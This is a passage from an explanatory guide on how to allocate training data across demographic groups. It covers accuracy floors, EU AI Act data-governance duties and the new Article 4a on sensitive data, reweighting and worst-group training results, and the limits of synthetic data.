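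A minimum number of examples per group is easy to state and check, and it provides data the developer needs anyway to measure the model's progress on each group. But it does not guarantee a good result. With 100 images from every country, the model performs slightly worse on country 2 than it did with no images from that country, because meeting country 3's minimum uses money that would have bought more images elsewhere.

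The floor on performance guarantees what people in the group care about. Here it also protects the weakest countries best and lowers the average the least, by about 1. The higher the floor, the more each further increase lowers the average. A floor of 18.5 lowers the average to 19.4, and 18.8 is the highest floor the budget allows.

To plan for a floor, the developer has to know the learning curves reasonably well, because some floors can't be reached with any amount of data. In the earlier example of two groups, group B's error would never fall below 19. The developer therefore needs a spending limit and a decision about what to do if the group doesn't reach the floor within it, such as not using the model for that group.

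Checking whether a group meets an accuracy floor also takes test data. If the floor is 80% and the model is right for 85% of the group, it takes about 200 test people from that group for the difference to be twice its standard error.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, limits a developer's choices in some cases. Its Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. As set out in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an unofficial copy of the text, developers have to:

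- examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them
- use training and test data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors.

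The Act's introductory text also applies the last standard to labels, so a developer can't meet it just by adding badly labeled data from more people.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply are late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

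Even when the duties apply, they don't specify how many examples a developer should collect from each group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and the developer can afford 2,000 examples. Proportional sampling gives the group 20 examples, which matches its share of the population but is too few to train or test on. Splitting the examples equally between this group and everyone else gives it 1,000, which overrepresents the group but may serve it much better. A developer could defend either dataset as representative in some sense, and the word "sufficiently" does not specify which sense applies.

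Cai and colleagues warn against writing a fixed sampling method into future rules, because the method's effect on performance depends on data prices and learning curves. The current rules don't prohibit greedy allocation, but collecting no data from a group that the system will serve would probably be hard to defend. Collecting a minimum amount of data from each group and testing the system on each one makes the developer's position much stronger.

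The law also affects whether a developer can record people's groups at all. EU data-protection rules give extra protection to special categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health, as the National Law Review notes. Sex and age are not among them. The 2026 regulation added an Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data exceptionally, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to meet six conditions:

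1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security measures protect the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
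6. The developer's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The original Act had a similar exception, but only for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. The article already applies, so that developers can prepare for the later deadlines.

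The conditions make it awkward to collect data in steps. The greedy rule uses the group of every person in the test set after each purchase, so the developer has to keep this information until the collection ends. After the developer deletes it, nobody can use the same test set to check next year's model for the same groups. The fourth condition could also make it hard to hire outside labellers or let an independent auditor repeat the tests. EU law separately allows the use of sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, so a developer who recruits volunteers may not need the exception.

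### Reweighting and worst-group training

A developer can often help a group without collecting anything, by making its existing examples count for more in training. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by

group's share of the population / group's share of the training data

Suppose a group is 10% of the population but supplies only 10 of 1,000 training examples. To match the population, each of its examples gets a weight of 10, and each of the others a weight of about 0.91. The weighted average loss is then correct on average for the whole population, but it depends heavily on ten people. If losses vary equally within both groups, this average is as noisy as an unweighted one over 550 examples. If 100 of the 1,000 examples came from the group, no weighting would be necessary, and the average would have the full precision of 1,000 examples.

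Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that weighting adds the least noise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the losses within that group. If a group's weight is above that level, the developer could get the same average with less noise by collecting more examples from the group and lowering its weight.

Worst-group training adjusts the model to lower the highest group loss, so the emphasis on each group changes during training. Unlike worst-group sampling, it uses only data the developer already has.

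Rolf and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on five datasets. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%.

| Task | Groups | Effect of reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (moves by air or land) | Animals, vehicles | Some help for a nearly absent group | Helped more |
| Skin lesions | Aged 55 and over, under 55 | Some help for a nearly absent group | Helped more |
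| Book reviews | History, fantasy | Raised the loss | Not tested |
| Completing an online course | Two levels of education | Little effect | Not tested |
| High income | Women, men | Little effect | Not tested |

In the two image tasks, both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data, and much less when the allocation was good. When fewer than 20% of the skin images came from older patients, worst-group training even lowered the loss for the whole population. Rolf and colleagues conclude that these methods are useful partly because they make up for a poor allocation. Only one of the tests of worst-group training involved demographic groups, so the evidence for that method is limited.

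Both methods cost little, so it makes sense to try them before ordering more data. If they close most of the gap, the developer may not need it. If they don't, the group may have too few examples for any weighting to help, or its errors may come from noise, a poor model or bad labels.

Including each person's group as a model input is another cheap option, but Rolf and colleagues found that it could make results worse for a group with very few training examples. This is probably because the model then has to learn group-specific patterns from those few examples.

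### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial examples, usually generated by a model trained on real ones. It appeals to developers when people are hard to reach or unwilling to take part, and the first condition of Article 4a requires developers to consider it before using sensitive data to correct bias.

Artificial examples can't add information that wasn't already in the model that generated them. Suppose a developer wants to know a group's average blood pressure, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 10. With 50 real people, the average has a standard error of 1.41. The developer then fits a bell curve to the 50 measurements and draws 5,000 artificial people from it. The standard formula gives their average a standard error of 0.14, but if the 50 real people happened to have unusually high blood pressure, the artificial people will too. The true standard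 error is 1.42, slightly larger than with the 50 real people alone.

The same applies to a classifier trained on artificial examples. They can help if the model that generates them has learned something useful from other data. For example, it may have learned from photographs of many other people how lighting changes a face's appearance. The developer could then use it to produce each of the group's 50 faces under 20 kinds of lighting. The new images may make the classifier less sensitive to lighting, but they don't show what the rest of the group looks like. If the generating model has learned mostly from other groups, it may also give the faces features that are rare in this one.

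Synthetic data does not always protect privacy, since a generating model trained on very few people can produce near-copies of their data. It also can't replace a test set of real people from the group, because a classifier that shares the generating model's mistakes would do well on synthetic examples but badly on real people.
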